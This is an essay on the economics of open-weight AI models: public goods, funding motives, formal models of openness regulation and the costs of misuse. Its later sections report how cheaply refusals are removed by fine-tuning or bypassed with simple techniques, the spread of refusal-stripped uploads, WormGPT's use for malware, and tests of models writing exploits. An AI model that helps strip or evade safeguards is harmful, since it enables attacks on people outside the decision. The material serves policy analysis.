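# Are openly released AI model weights a public good or a shared risk?

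## What open weights are and how economists sort goods

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine what the model does with the text, images or other data it receives. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, only through an interface its developer controls.

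Some people call the release of model weights a public good, and others call it a shared risk. Both descriptions borrow from public economics, the branch of economics that deals with things people enjoy or suffer in common. The terms have fairly exact meanings there, and a term that fits a file of weights may not fit the damage someone does with it.

### What a downloaded copy allows

To run a language model, a computer turns a passage of text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function f. One unit of the network computes y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. After many layers of such units, the computer has a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In training, the developer's machines compare those probabilities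 with the token that actually came next and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. The code that does the multiplying is short, and much of it is free. Most of what the developer paid for ends up in the weights, so whoever has the file of weights can run the model.

The files vary widely in size. On its Kimi site, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning roughly three trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is about three terabytes. It fits on a hard disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes a cluster of data-centre chips. Other models are far smaller. Meta's Muse Glimmer runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source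 AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing what they ask. They can also share the weights, study them to learn how the model produces its answers, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training, and outsiders do it often. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen, the family released by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026).

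Fine-tuning can alter any trained behaviour, including a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Such refusals are one kind of safeguard, meaning a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Filters and account monitoring are also safeguards, but they run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro first through an interface and then as a download, which shows how the two differ. It opened the model to paying customers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison tried it through the interface on the first day, at a list price of $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. For those twelve days Moonshot could log requests, block them, raise the price, close an account or withdraw the model. Then it posted the weights on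 Hugging Face, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot still has those powers over its own service, but not over other people's copies.

A developer can offer a model both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Millward (2026) explains in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon sells access to its Ergo model through its cloud service and also lets customers download the weights.

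### Degrees of openness

Open-weight and open-source models are different, though people often call both "open source". In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate the work. By that standard, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight only. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, are open source. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind it.

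Full openness is rare among the better-known models. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, expects developers to describe their training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none met this requirement. A Swiss public consortium went further. It trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

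Even a scale with three or four steps leaves things out. The legal scholars and engineer Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, split an AI system into eight components:

- computing power
- data
- source code
- model weights
- system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model)
- operational controls and records
- the application built on top
- the people involved

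Each of these can be more or less open independently of the others. For example, a company might publish its weights under a licence that forbids some uses but keep its data secret. Nobel and colleagues complain that policymakers tend to overlook these distinctions, and cite the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

Of the eight, the weights matter most for questions of risk and cost. A person needs them to run or alter the model, and can do both without the training data. The data and code matter more to someone who wants to check how the developer made the model or build a similar one.

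### Who releases the leading open models

At the start of December 2026, the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the most capable American one was Amazon Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked them on 3 December using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that tracks capability over time on one scale. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo 323, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Both open-weight models were some months behind it.

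Amazon (2026) published a comparison when it released Ergo, with partly different results. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal coding tests, but Kimi did better on most of the public benchmarks. Amazon kept its internal tasks out of Ergo's training data, but it also chose them, so the public results are safer to rely on.

| Model | Developer | Country | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
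| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 4 November 2026 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 1 December 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | China | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | By September 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | After mid-October 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | October 2026 |

These are some of the leading models, and their order changes within weeks. In a ranking Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for first among models whose weights were already available. Kimi passed both eight days later. Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model when Meta released it in October, but Ergo had passed it by the start of December.

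Chinese companies have led overall for longer than any single model has. In mid-October 2026, Lambert estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Meta's new model and one from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

### Rivalry, excludability and the four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. A loaf of bread is rival, but a radio broadcast is not, because my listening to it leaves no less for you. Paul Samuelson expressed this difference mathematically in 1954. Let X be the total amount of a good and xᵢ the amount that person i consumes. For a rival good, the individual amounts add up to the total, so X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. For a non-rival good, each person can consume the whole amount, so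 xᵢ = X for each i.

The second property is excludability. A good is excludable if someone can feasibly keep people from using it. A baker can withhold bread from anyone who doesn't pay, but a town has no practical way to switch off the street lights only for residents who refuse to pay. Together, the two properties define four kinds of goods.

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude people from |
|---|---|---|
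| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: a fishery |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film-streaming subscription | Public good: street lighting |

Both properties come in degrees. A road is non-rival at night but rival in rush hour, when each extra car slows the others down. Excludability depends on technology and law as well as on the good. Anyone with an aerial could watch early television, until scrambled signals let broadcasters charge for it. A developer can also make a model non-excludable by releasing its weights. Moonshot could turn customers away from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but could no longer keep anyone from using it after 4 November, although the weights were the same.

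Economists call something a "public good" if it is non-rival and hard to keep from people, whether or not a government provides it or the public benefits from it. People debating open weights often use the term to mean something that benefits the public, but showing that a file meets the economists' definition does not establish that it does.

"Common-pool resource" is just as easy to misapply, because people use "the commons" loosely for anything they share. A fishery belongs in that cell because other boats cannot catch the fish that one boat lands. If the fleet takes fish faster than they breed, the stock collapses. Depletion defines the problem, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that tried to prevent it. Something that nobody can use up does not have this problem, however widely people share it.

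An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Examples include the pollination an orchard gets from a neighbor's bees and the sleep residents lose to loud music from a bar.

A public bad is a harm that falls on everyone and that no one can opt out of, such as polluted air. It is the harmful counterpart of a public good and is also non-rival, since one person breathing smog leaves no less of it for others. Many externalities are much narrower. Noise from a bar, for example, bothers only one street.

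Free riding means benefiting from a good without contributing to its cost. Suppose ten households live behind a river bank, and a flood wall would cost $6,000 and save each of them $1,000 in damage. Together they would avoid $10,000 of damage for $6,000, so the wall is worth building. But a household that paid for it alone would spend $5,000 more than it saved, while one that let its neighbours pay would get the same protection for nothing. Each household has a reason to wait for the others to pay, so the wall may never be built.

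### The weights, the harm and the capacity to absorb it

The question of whether open weights are a public good or a shared risk combines three things that may belong in different parts of the table. Suppose an engineer publishes plans for a cheap coal stove, and households across a valley build it. The plans are non-rival, because a thousand people can copy them without leaving less for anyone else. The smoke is a public bad that everyone in the valley breathes. The valley's air can carry off only a certain amount of smoke each day, so twenty stoves may go unnoticed while forty produce a lasting smog. Each stove uses some of that capacity and leaves less for the others, so the air's capacity, unlike the plans, is a common-pool resource, as a fishery is.

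The same division applies to a case that Nobel and colleagues recount. Criminals used WormGPT, a system based on the open model GPT-J, to write malware and convincing phishing emails. The first thing is the file of GPT-J's weights, which the criminals copied without taking it from anyone else. The second is the harm, here the money and data that people lost. The third is the time and skill of those who deal with such attacks, such as bank fraud staff or the engineers who repair infected systems.

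Harms from misuse differ in who suffers and in whether people can protect themselves individually. A phishing email written with an open model harms a particular victim who had no say in the decision to publish the weights, which makes the harm an externality but hardly a public bad. If someone used a model to help start an epidemic or bring down a power grid, the damage would be a public bad, because it would reach nearly everyone in the area and no one could avoid it.

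The least familiar of the three is the capacity to absorb harm, or the shared safety margin. It is the amount of misuse that defenders and institutions can absorb before serious harm rises sharply. Parts of it look rival, because an analyst working on one break-in cannot work on another at the same time, and a hospital bed holds one patient at a time. Other parts do not, because every user can install a fix for a software flaw without leaving less for others. The margin can also grow, since governments and firms can hire more analysts, whereas the valley cannot increase its wind.

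## What can be shared without limit, and who pays for it

Once released, an open model's weights are a public good in the economists' sense because they are neither rival nor excludable. But to use them, people also need chips, electricity, a site to download them from and software that someone maintains.

### The parts of an open model

| Part | Rival? | Can someone exclude others? |
|---|---|---|
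| Weights, once released | No | No |
| Computing power to run them | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting of the files | Yes, when traffic is heavy | Yes |
| Labour of maintenance and documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Published fixes and documents | No | No |

Computing power is a private good. A chip can process only so many tokens a second, so one customer's long job leaves less capacity for others, and the chip's owner can turn customers away. Maintenance is partly private and partly public. An engineer who spends an afternoon repairing the code that runs Qwen can't spend that afternoon on something else, but once she publishes the repair, everyone can use it.

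Most people can't run the largest models because they don't have the hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up three terabytes, which would fill the memory of fifteen data-centre chips with 200 gigabytes each. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, considers even the slightly smaller Kimi K3 very unlikely to run on anyone's own machines. A village school can't afford the chips for such a model, even if the licence lets the school run it.

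In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) describe weights alone as "inert" and argue that open-source AI will provide public goods as open-source software did only if public institutions also pay for computing power, fine-tuning and deployment. Most free software runs on an ordinary laptop, whereas a large model costs money every time someone uses it. In a footnote, they call frontier models "impure public goods" or club goods, and compare them with a lighthouse financed by dues from shipowners.

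Their argument is right about the service but too strong about the file. A person without chips can rent them or pay a hosting company by the token, and several companies may host the same open model and compete on price. Tan and colleagues reply that such hosting is fragile because a company can withdraw it, but another host can then load the same weights. A bigger danger is that the developer stops releasing new models, because competition among hosts doesn't help with that.

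### Knowledge that needs upkeep

Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom argued in 2007 that people can study knowledge as a commons even though one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The equipment that stores and transmits knowledge can become congested, and the labour that keeps it accurate is limited. Readers of an online encyclopedia, for example, don't use up its articles, but its servers can slow down and its volunteers have limited time. A community that shares knowledge therefore needs rules about who contributes to its upkeep.

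Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies this argument to five layers of AI: data, computing power, models, evaluation and energy. He argues that each is "subtractable" in some way, meaning that uncontrolled use or too little upkeep degrades it. People have to remove duplicates from training data and record where each item came from. Code libraries stop working as the software around them changes. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, lose their value once developers train models on the questions.

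Only some of these problems resemble overfishing. Fish stocks recover when fleets stop fishing, but a neglected code library does not improve when people stop using it. Someone has to maintain it, which makes its upkeep a free-rider problem. Benchmarks are closer to a fishery, because training on the questions spoils them for everyone else. A shared computing cluster is closer still.

The weights themselves are the weakest example of a subtractable resource. Garrido-Merchán concedes that they are non-rival once released, but argues that their governance has a subtractable element because the developer decides whether to offer an interface, restricted downloads or open downloads. That decision affects who gets the weights, but it doesn't deplete them.

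### When a shared good is worth its cost

Samuelson's 1954 paper also contains the test for whether a non-rival good is worth producing. Since everyone uses the same unit, one adds up what it is worth to each of them. If user i values the good at vᵢ and it costs C to produce, it is worth producing when

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ C.

That version of the rule applies to a good that either exists or doesn't. For a good that comes in varying amounts, such as hours of street lighting, the rule applies to each additional unit. It is worth adding hours until the combined value residents place on one more hour equals its cost.

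Suppose three users value a model at 5, 3 and 2, and it costs 8 to make. Together they value it at 10, so they would gain 2 as a group if it were made. But even the user who values it most would lose 3 by paying for it alone. If each waits for someone else to pay, nobody makes the model.

A developer who keeps the model closed and charges for access does no better. A price of 5 attracts one customer and brings in 5. A price of 3 attracts two customers and brings in 6, and a price of 2 attracts three and also brings in 6. No single price covers the cost. A developer who knew everyone's valuation could charge 4, 2.4 and 1.6, which adds up to 8 and leaves each user better off. But users who expect such prices have a reason to pretend the model is worth little to them.

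The sum should count each user's valuation minus the computing cost of running the model. If that cost is 0.5 for each of the three users, their net valuations add up to 8.5, and the model is still worth making. If it is 1 each, they add up to 7, and the model is not worth making. Cheaper chips can therefore make a free model worth producing.

### What open software and open models are worth

Economists cannot estimate the value of free software from sales, because nobody buys it. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) instead estimates the cost of replacing it. Rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion, but if every firm that uses it had to write its own version, the total would be about $8.8 trillion. The figures are so far apart because software is non-rival, so thousands of firms can use the same code. The larger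 figure surely overstates the software's value, because without free software most firms would buy a shared product from a supplier, or do without, rather than write their own.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) matched benchmark scores with prices and usage from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, although open ones cost about 84% less and usually caught up in performance within three to six months. The paper also calculated how much customers would have saved by switching when they were paying for a closed model and a cheaper open one scored better.

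Customers on OpenRouter alone could have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue scaled the result up in three ways, using a survey of the market, Google's published token counts and an estimate of OpenAI's revenue. The totals ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year, and their preferred figure was $24.8 billion. To estimate how much users of open models were already saving, they calculated the effect of moving those users to closed models, and got only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

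A customer may have good reasons to pay more, such as trust in the supplier, reluctance to use a Chinese model or the trouble of switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and treat their figure as a measure of how much these reasons matter. They also leave out chatbots, fine-tuned models and anything people run on their own machines, so they miss much of what is distinctive about open weights.

The $24.8 billion is also hard to treat as a benefit to society. Suppose a customer switches from a closed model at $6 to an open one at $1, and both cost $1 to run. The customer saves $5, but the closed developer loses the same $5, which it may have been using to train its next model. Savings of this kind are largely a transfer from the developer to the customer. They are not the sum of valuations in Samuelson's test, and they are little help in judging whether an open model was worth its training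 cost.

The data has also aged quickly. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, puts open models' share of tokens at 69.1% in a later snapshot of OpenRouter. Actual savings are therefore probably much larger now than in 2025, at least among developers who use OpenRouter. They can switch models easily, while large companies may be slower to do so.

### Why companies pay for models they give away

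Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts at a 2025 conference, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk quotes the remark as a fair summary of the economics. Amazon has since released the weights of Ergo.

Amazon also sells computing power, and the prospect of selling related products like this probably best explains much of what companies release. Cloud services and chips are complements of open models, meaning people buy more of them when models are cheap, as they buy more ink when printers are cheap. In the three-user example, a chip maker that expected more than 8 in extra profit could pay for the whole model and let everyone use it free. Nvidia sells chips, Alibaba and Google sell cloud services, and IBM sells consulting and software to companies that use its Granite models.

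A free model can also weaken a rival. If customers can get something nearly as good for the cost of the computing, a company that depends on selling access to its models has to lower its prices, while a company that earns its money elsewhere loses much less. Meta and Google can afford to give models away because they have large advertising profits, but those profits are not a reason to do it.

Developers may also gain reputation, or learn from what outsiders do with their models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate how much these benefits matter. They found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and concluded that companies open their models mainly because outside developers' work improves later generations. But their method assumes that each company chooses the degree of openness that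 is most profitable over time. It therefore attributes any openness that short-term revenue doesn't explain to long-term value, even if the company was actually following a government's wishes or making a mistake.

Government support certainly helps fund open models in China. RedMonk points to an $8 billion national AI fund that helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. How much those companies depend on it is unclear, and Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, doubts that outsiders can work it out. Artzi adds that closed developers may also be paying part of the cost. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the accusations are true, the developers of some open models are free riding on money that closed developers spent.

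Few of these motives commit a developer to releasing its next model openly. Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on Kimi K3 than on K2. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 but did not release an open version until October. Non-profit and academic groups are more consistent, but fewer people use their models. In May 2025, Tan and colleagues counted six million monthly downloads of one small Llama model, against 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for a comparable OLMo model.

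Sellers of complements can pay for upkeep as well as for models. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The price includes a base of about $11.9 billion and up to $1 billion in equity to keep the staff, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*). The site holds more than three million models and has over 18 million users. Nvidia is already its largest contributor of models and data (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD*).

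Nvidia has an interest in keeping Hugging Face busy, since everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will stay open to every developer and will not require Nvidia hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) interprets the purchase as an attempt to increase Nvidia's control over the software and tools around AI. Nvidia could keep Huang's promise and still be attempting this. Other sites could host copies of the weights, so the weights would remain non-excludable whatever Nvidia did. But Nvidia would control the site's search pages, accounts and storage, which are excludable.

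### Why better models tend to stay closed

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat a release as a game between two players. A "generalist" has a model with performance α₀ and chooses its openness ω, from 0 (withheld) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). A "specialist" then fine-tunes the model and raises its performance to α₁. The revenue equals α₁. Before either of them moves, they bargain over δ, the share of revenue that the generalist can collect on a closed model. Leaving regulation aside, their payoffs are:

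- Generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω)
- Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Here ε is the reputation the generalist gains from an open model, and c is the cost of running the model, which shifts to the specialist as openness rises. The term α₀ω is the cost of preparing a release, including documentation and safety work. Dividing by ω in the specialist's payoff makes a closed model very expensive to improve.

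A numerical example with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.3 and c = 0.1, comparing only the two extremes, shows why the generalist closes a good model. If the model is almost closed, the specialist adds nearly nothing and the generalist earns (0.5 − 0.1)α₀ = 0.4α₀. If it is fully open, the specialist's best choice is to add 0.45, and the generalist earns 0.3(α₀ + 0.45) − α₀ = 0.135 − 0.7α₀. With a weak model (α₀ = 0.1), the generalist earns 0.065 by opening it and 0.04 by closing it. With a strong model (α₀ = 1), the generalist loses 0.565 by opening it and earns 0.4 by closing it. The specialist adds 0.45 to an open model whatever its initial quality, but the fees the generalist gives up by opening it grow with α₀.

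The point at which the generalist switches to closing depends heavily on the assumption that a better model costs proportionally more to release. In this example, it switches at α₀ ≈ 0.12. If preparing a release cost nothing, it would switch only at 1.35, about eleven times as high. Posting a file costs about the same for a strong model as for a weak one, though testing a strong model for dangerous abilities may well cost more.

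The prediction fits Google, which gives away smaller models and sells its best ones. It fits Moonshot less well, because the company openly released its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The game has no competing developers, so it cannot represent a company that opens its best model because customers could otherwise buy a better closed one from a rival. Qiu and colleagues also assume that more openness is generally good, and leave safety risks for later work.

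They use the game to study rules that penalise developers whose models fall short of a legal standard of openness. For weak models, some combinations of standard and penalty leave both players better off. For strong models, a penalty that is small relative to the standard costs the developer money, and the model stays closed. If the standard and the penalty are both very high, the developer may not offer the model at all.

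### When required openness backfires

A rule that forces developers to be more open could also affect what they charge. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies this with a two-period game. A developer sets a licence fee and a level of openness, and a "deployer" adapts the model for an application. In the second period, a competitor enters with its own cheap model.

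A more open model is easier for deployers to adapt, but the published material also makes it easier for them to switch to a competitor's model. The more a deployer has used the developer's model, though, the easier it is to stay with it. The deployer stays when kQ₁ ≥ η₁, where Q₁ is the deployer's effort in the first period, k is the strength of learning from experience, and η₁ is the developer's openness.

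The developer chooses among three strategies as learning gets stronger, first reducing openness and then increasing it. When learning is weak, it chooses Harvest, opening fully, charging a high fee and letting the deployer leave later. When learning is stronger, it chooses Defend, keeping the high fee but restricting openness so that the deployer stays. When learning is stronger still, it chooses Dominate, cutting the fee and opening up again because heavy use now will tie the deployer to its model.

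Now suppose a law requires full openness. The developer can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee. At the parameter values Xu and colleagues use for their main graphs, with k = 0.26, their formulas give these results:

| | Developer decides | Law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| First-period openness | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| First-period effort by the deployer | 5.42 | 3.13 |
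| Second-period effort by the deployer | 13.55 | 14.06 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The model becomes slightly more open, but the fee rises fivefold, so the deployer does much less with it at first. The second period goes better than before, but not enough to make up for the early drop. The paper calls this an "openness trap".

In the model, the trap occurs only in a narrow range. At these values, k can run from 0 to about 0.267, and the law lowers welfare only when k is above 0.257. It raises welfare between 0.192 and 0.257 and makes no difference below 0.192. The trap can disappear if deployers can carry their experience over to another model. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any market. They also support a weaker conclusion than some readers drew from earlier versions. Qiu and colleagues, for example, cite a 2024 version and describe partial openness as leaving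 everyone worse off than no openness.

The trap also arises only if the developer can charge a high fee for a fully open model. That is plausible if the company controls the only convenient service or the licence forbids others to offer one. When anyone may host the weights, competitors can undercut the fee, as happened with the open models that Nagle and Yue studied. The result is therefore a better warning about requiring closed developers to publish documentation and tools than about releasing weights under a permissive licence.

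### Do markets restrict access too much?

In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue that companies keep language models more closed than is good for society. They support this with an index of "publicness" that gives equal weight to non-rivalry, ease of access and net benefits to others. Meta's Llama scores highest at 0.767 and ChatGPT lowest at 0.383.

The index is a poor guide to what kind of good a model is. It gives Claude 0.98 for non-rivalry and Qwen only 0.30, although anyone can copy Qwen's weights and nobody outside Anthropic can copy Claude's. The non-rivalry scores are based on user numbers and request limits, which describe how crowded a service is. Access counts for a third of the overall score, so open models also start with an advantage.

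Their main argument is a proof. Let E be the degree to which a company restricts access. A company that cares only about its own profit ignores what a little more restriction does to everyone else, which is

Δ = ∂CS/∂E + ∂X⁺/∂E − ∂X⁻/∂E,

where CS is the benefit to users beyond what they pay, X⁺ the good spillovers and X⁻ the bad ones. If Δ is negative, restriction hurts other people on balance, and the company restricts too much. Zhang and Zhang conclude that it must be negative, because restriction raises prices and reduces good spillovers.

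That covers the first two terms but not the third. If restricting access also prevents misuse, ∂X⁻/∂E is negative, and subtracting it raises Δ. Suppose restricting access slightly more reduces users' benefits by 3 and good spillovers by 4. If it also prevents 5 in harm, Δ is −2 and the market is too closed, but if it prevents 9, Δ is +2 and the market is too open. The proof works only if the lost benefits outweigh the prevented harm, which it assumes without showing.

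Their equation for harm makes the omission easy to miss. In it, harm grows with a model's use and market share, and shrinks with the company's spending on safety. Openness does not appear in the equation, but it affects harm indirectly, because they also assume that it attracts users, and more use means more harm. Safety spending also reduces harm equally for open and closed models in the equation, although anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune away the refusals that the spending paid for.

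## Costs and benefits to people who never use the model

A person who downloads a model and fine-tunes away its refusals may be testing a company's defences, satisfying their curiosity or preparing a crime. If a criminal later uses the altered model to lock a clinic's records and demand a ransom, the clinic and its patients bear the loss. As in the WormGPT case, this loss is an externality. Here, the developer's decision to publish the weights and the modifier's decision to remove the safeguards both led to it.

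People can settle some externalities by bargaining. The neighbours of a noisy workshop, for example, know who makes the noise and can offer to share the cost of soundproofing. A clinic can't bargain this way over an attack that uses an open model, because it doesn't know in advance that someone will attack it and may never learn which model the attacker used. Neither the model's developer nor the person who modified it expects to pay for the damage, so both have too little reason to prevent it.

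People who modify a model can also add to the harm without attacking anyone themselves, by uploading a copy with its safeguards removed. Others who lack the skill to remove them can then download that copy.

Open models can also benefit people who never use them. If a programmer uses one to find and repair a flaw in a free code library, everyone who runs the library is safer, and none of them pays the model's developer for it. A single release can both help and harm these people, so its overall effect on them depends on how large the benefits and harms are.

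### Estimating the harm

The expected harm to outsiders over a year, H, is the product of four factors:

H = N × p × Δs × D

N is the number of additional people who become capable of an attack because of the release. The chance that one of them makes an attempt is p. Δs is how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success, and D is the average damage from a successful attack.

In a hypothetical case, a release gives 2,000 more people the means to carry out a ransomware attack, and 1% of them try it within a year, which makes 20 attempts. The model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, from 2% to 7%, and a successful attack costs the victim $3 million. The expected harm is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × $3 million, or $3 million a year, which is equivalent to one extra successful attack. If the release earns the developer $1 million, the developer has a reason to go ahead even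 though others lose three times as much.

The example assumes that the same 20 people would have tried with worse tools if the model had not been released. If they would not have tried without it, the whole 7% counts, and the harm rises to $4.2 million. In either case, H should include only the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond existing models and other tools.

When the factors are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, the true harm in the example could be anywhere from about $37,000 to $243 million. Averages can also mislead, because a professional gang does more damage than a beginner, but the model may help the gang less because it already has good tools. It is safer to calculate the harm separately for each group of attackers and add up the results.

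Researchers have measured some of the formula's inputs. Studies of safeguard removal help estimate N, because more people can get a model without safeguards when removal is cheap. Tests in simulated networks help estimate Δs, though success in a simulation does not guarantee success against a company with its own security staff. Investigators can estimate D from past attacks. The hardest factor to measure is p, because people who consider a crime and decide against it leave no record.

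### How cheaply people can remove safeguards

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to remove the safeguards of 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. They used nine kinds of tampering, with up to 40 settings of each on every model. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more specific and convincing answers.

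All 21 models had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74. Other researchers had trained five of the models to resist tampering, and these failed too, so building safeguards that survive fine-tuning is still a research problem.

The altered models also stayed capable. The researchers counted only versions whose score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had fallen by 10% or less. Some tampering damages a model so badly that it will attempt any request but can no longer give useful help, so ignoring the damage would exaggerate the danger.

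Most of the leading open models are far larger than these. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed one of them, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, removing the model's safeguards cost about $1,200. That is a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model.

An attacker may not need to alter the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, and has a commercial interest in this comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with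 developing cyberattacks. It also noted that users who run any open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Models altered to remove their refusals are easy to find. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted models under a wider range of labels and found more than 6,500 in July, about 0.2% of the three million models on the site.

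These are counts of uploads, not of users or crimes. One model may appear in several sizes and file formats, and some uploads may have no users. Even a small share of the site's models could pose a large risk, because any number of attackers can use a single capable copy.

Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available in November. The company did not explain why it treated them differently. The rule is hard to apply because it depends on a model's purpose, and a general-purpose model without refusals has no single purpose. One developer of software that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into an "answering machine".

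Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers mass distribution of altered models different. In the formula, N is larger when anyone can download an altered model than it would be if only people with the necessary skill could obtain one.

Gizmodo describes a start-up in Palo Alto that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The company advertises it for security testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems with the client's permission, and many of its customers may well use it for that. But the service also makes the altered model available to people who don't have the expensive hardware needed to run it.

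### What models can do in tests

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company published the weights. They gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked it to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something it should not (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

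Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a scale that gives credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome was a model running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 did not reach it in any of the 41 tasks, and The Decoder notes that GLM-5.2 did not either. The most capable closed models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

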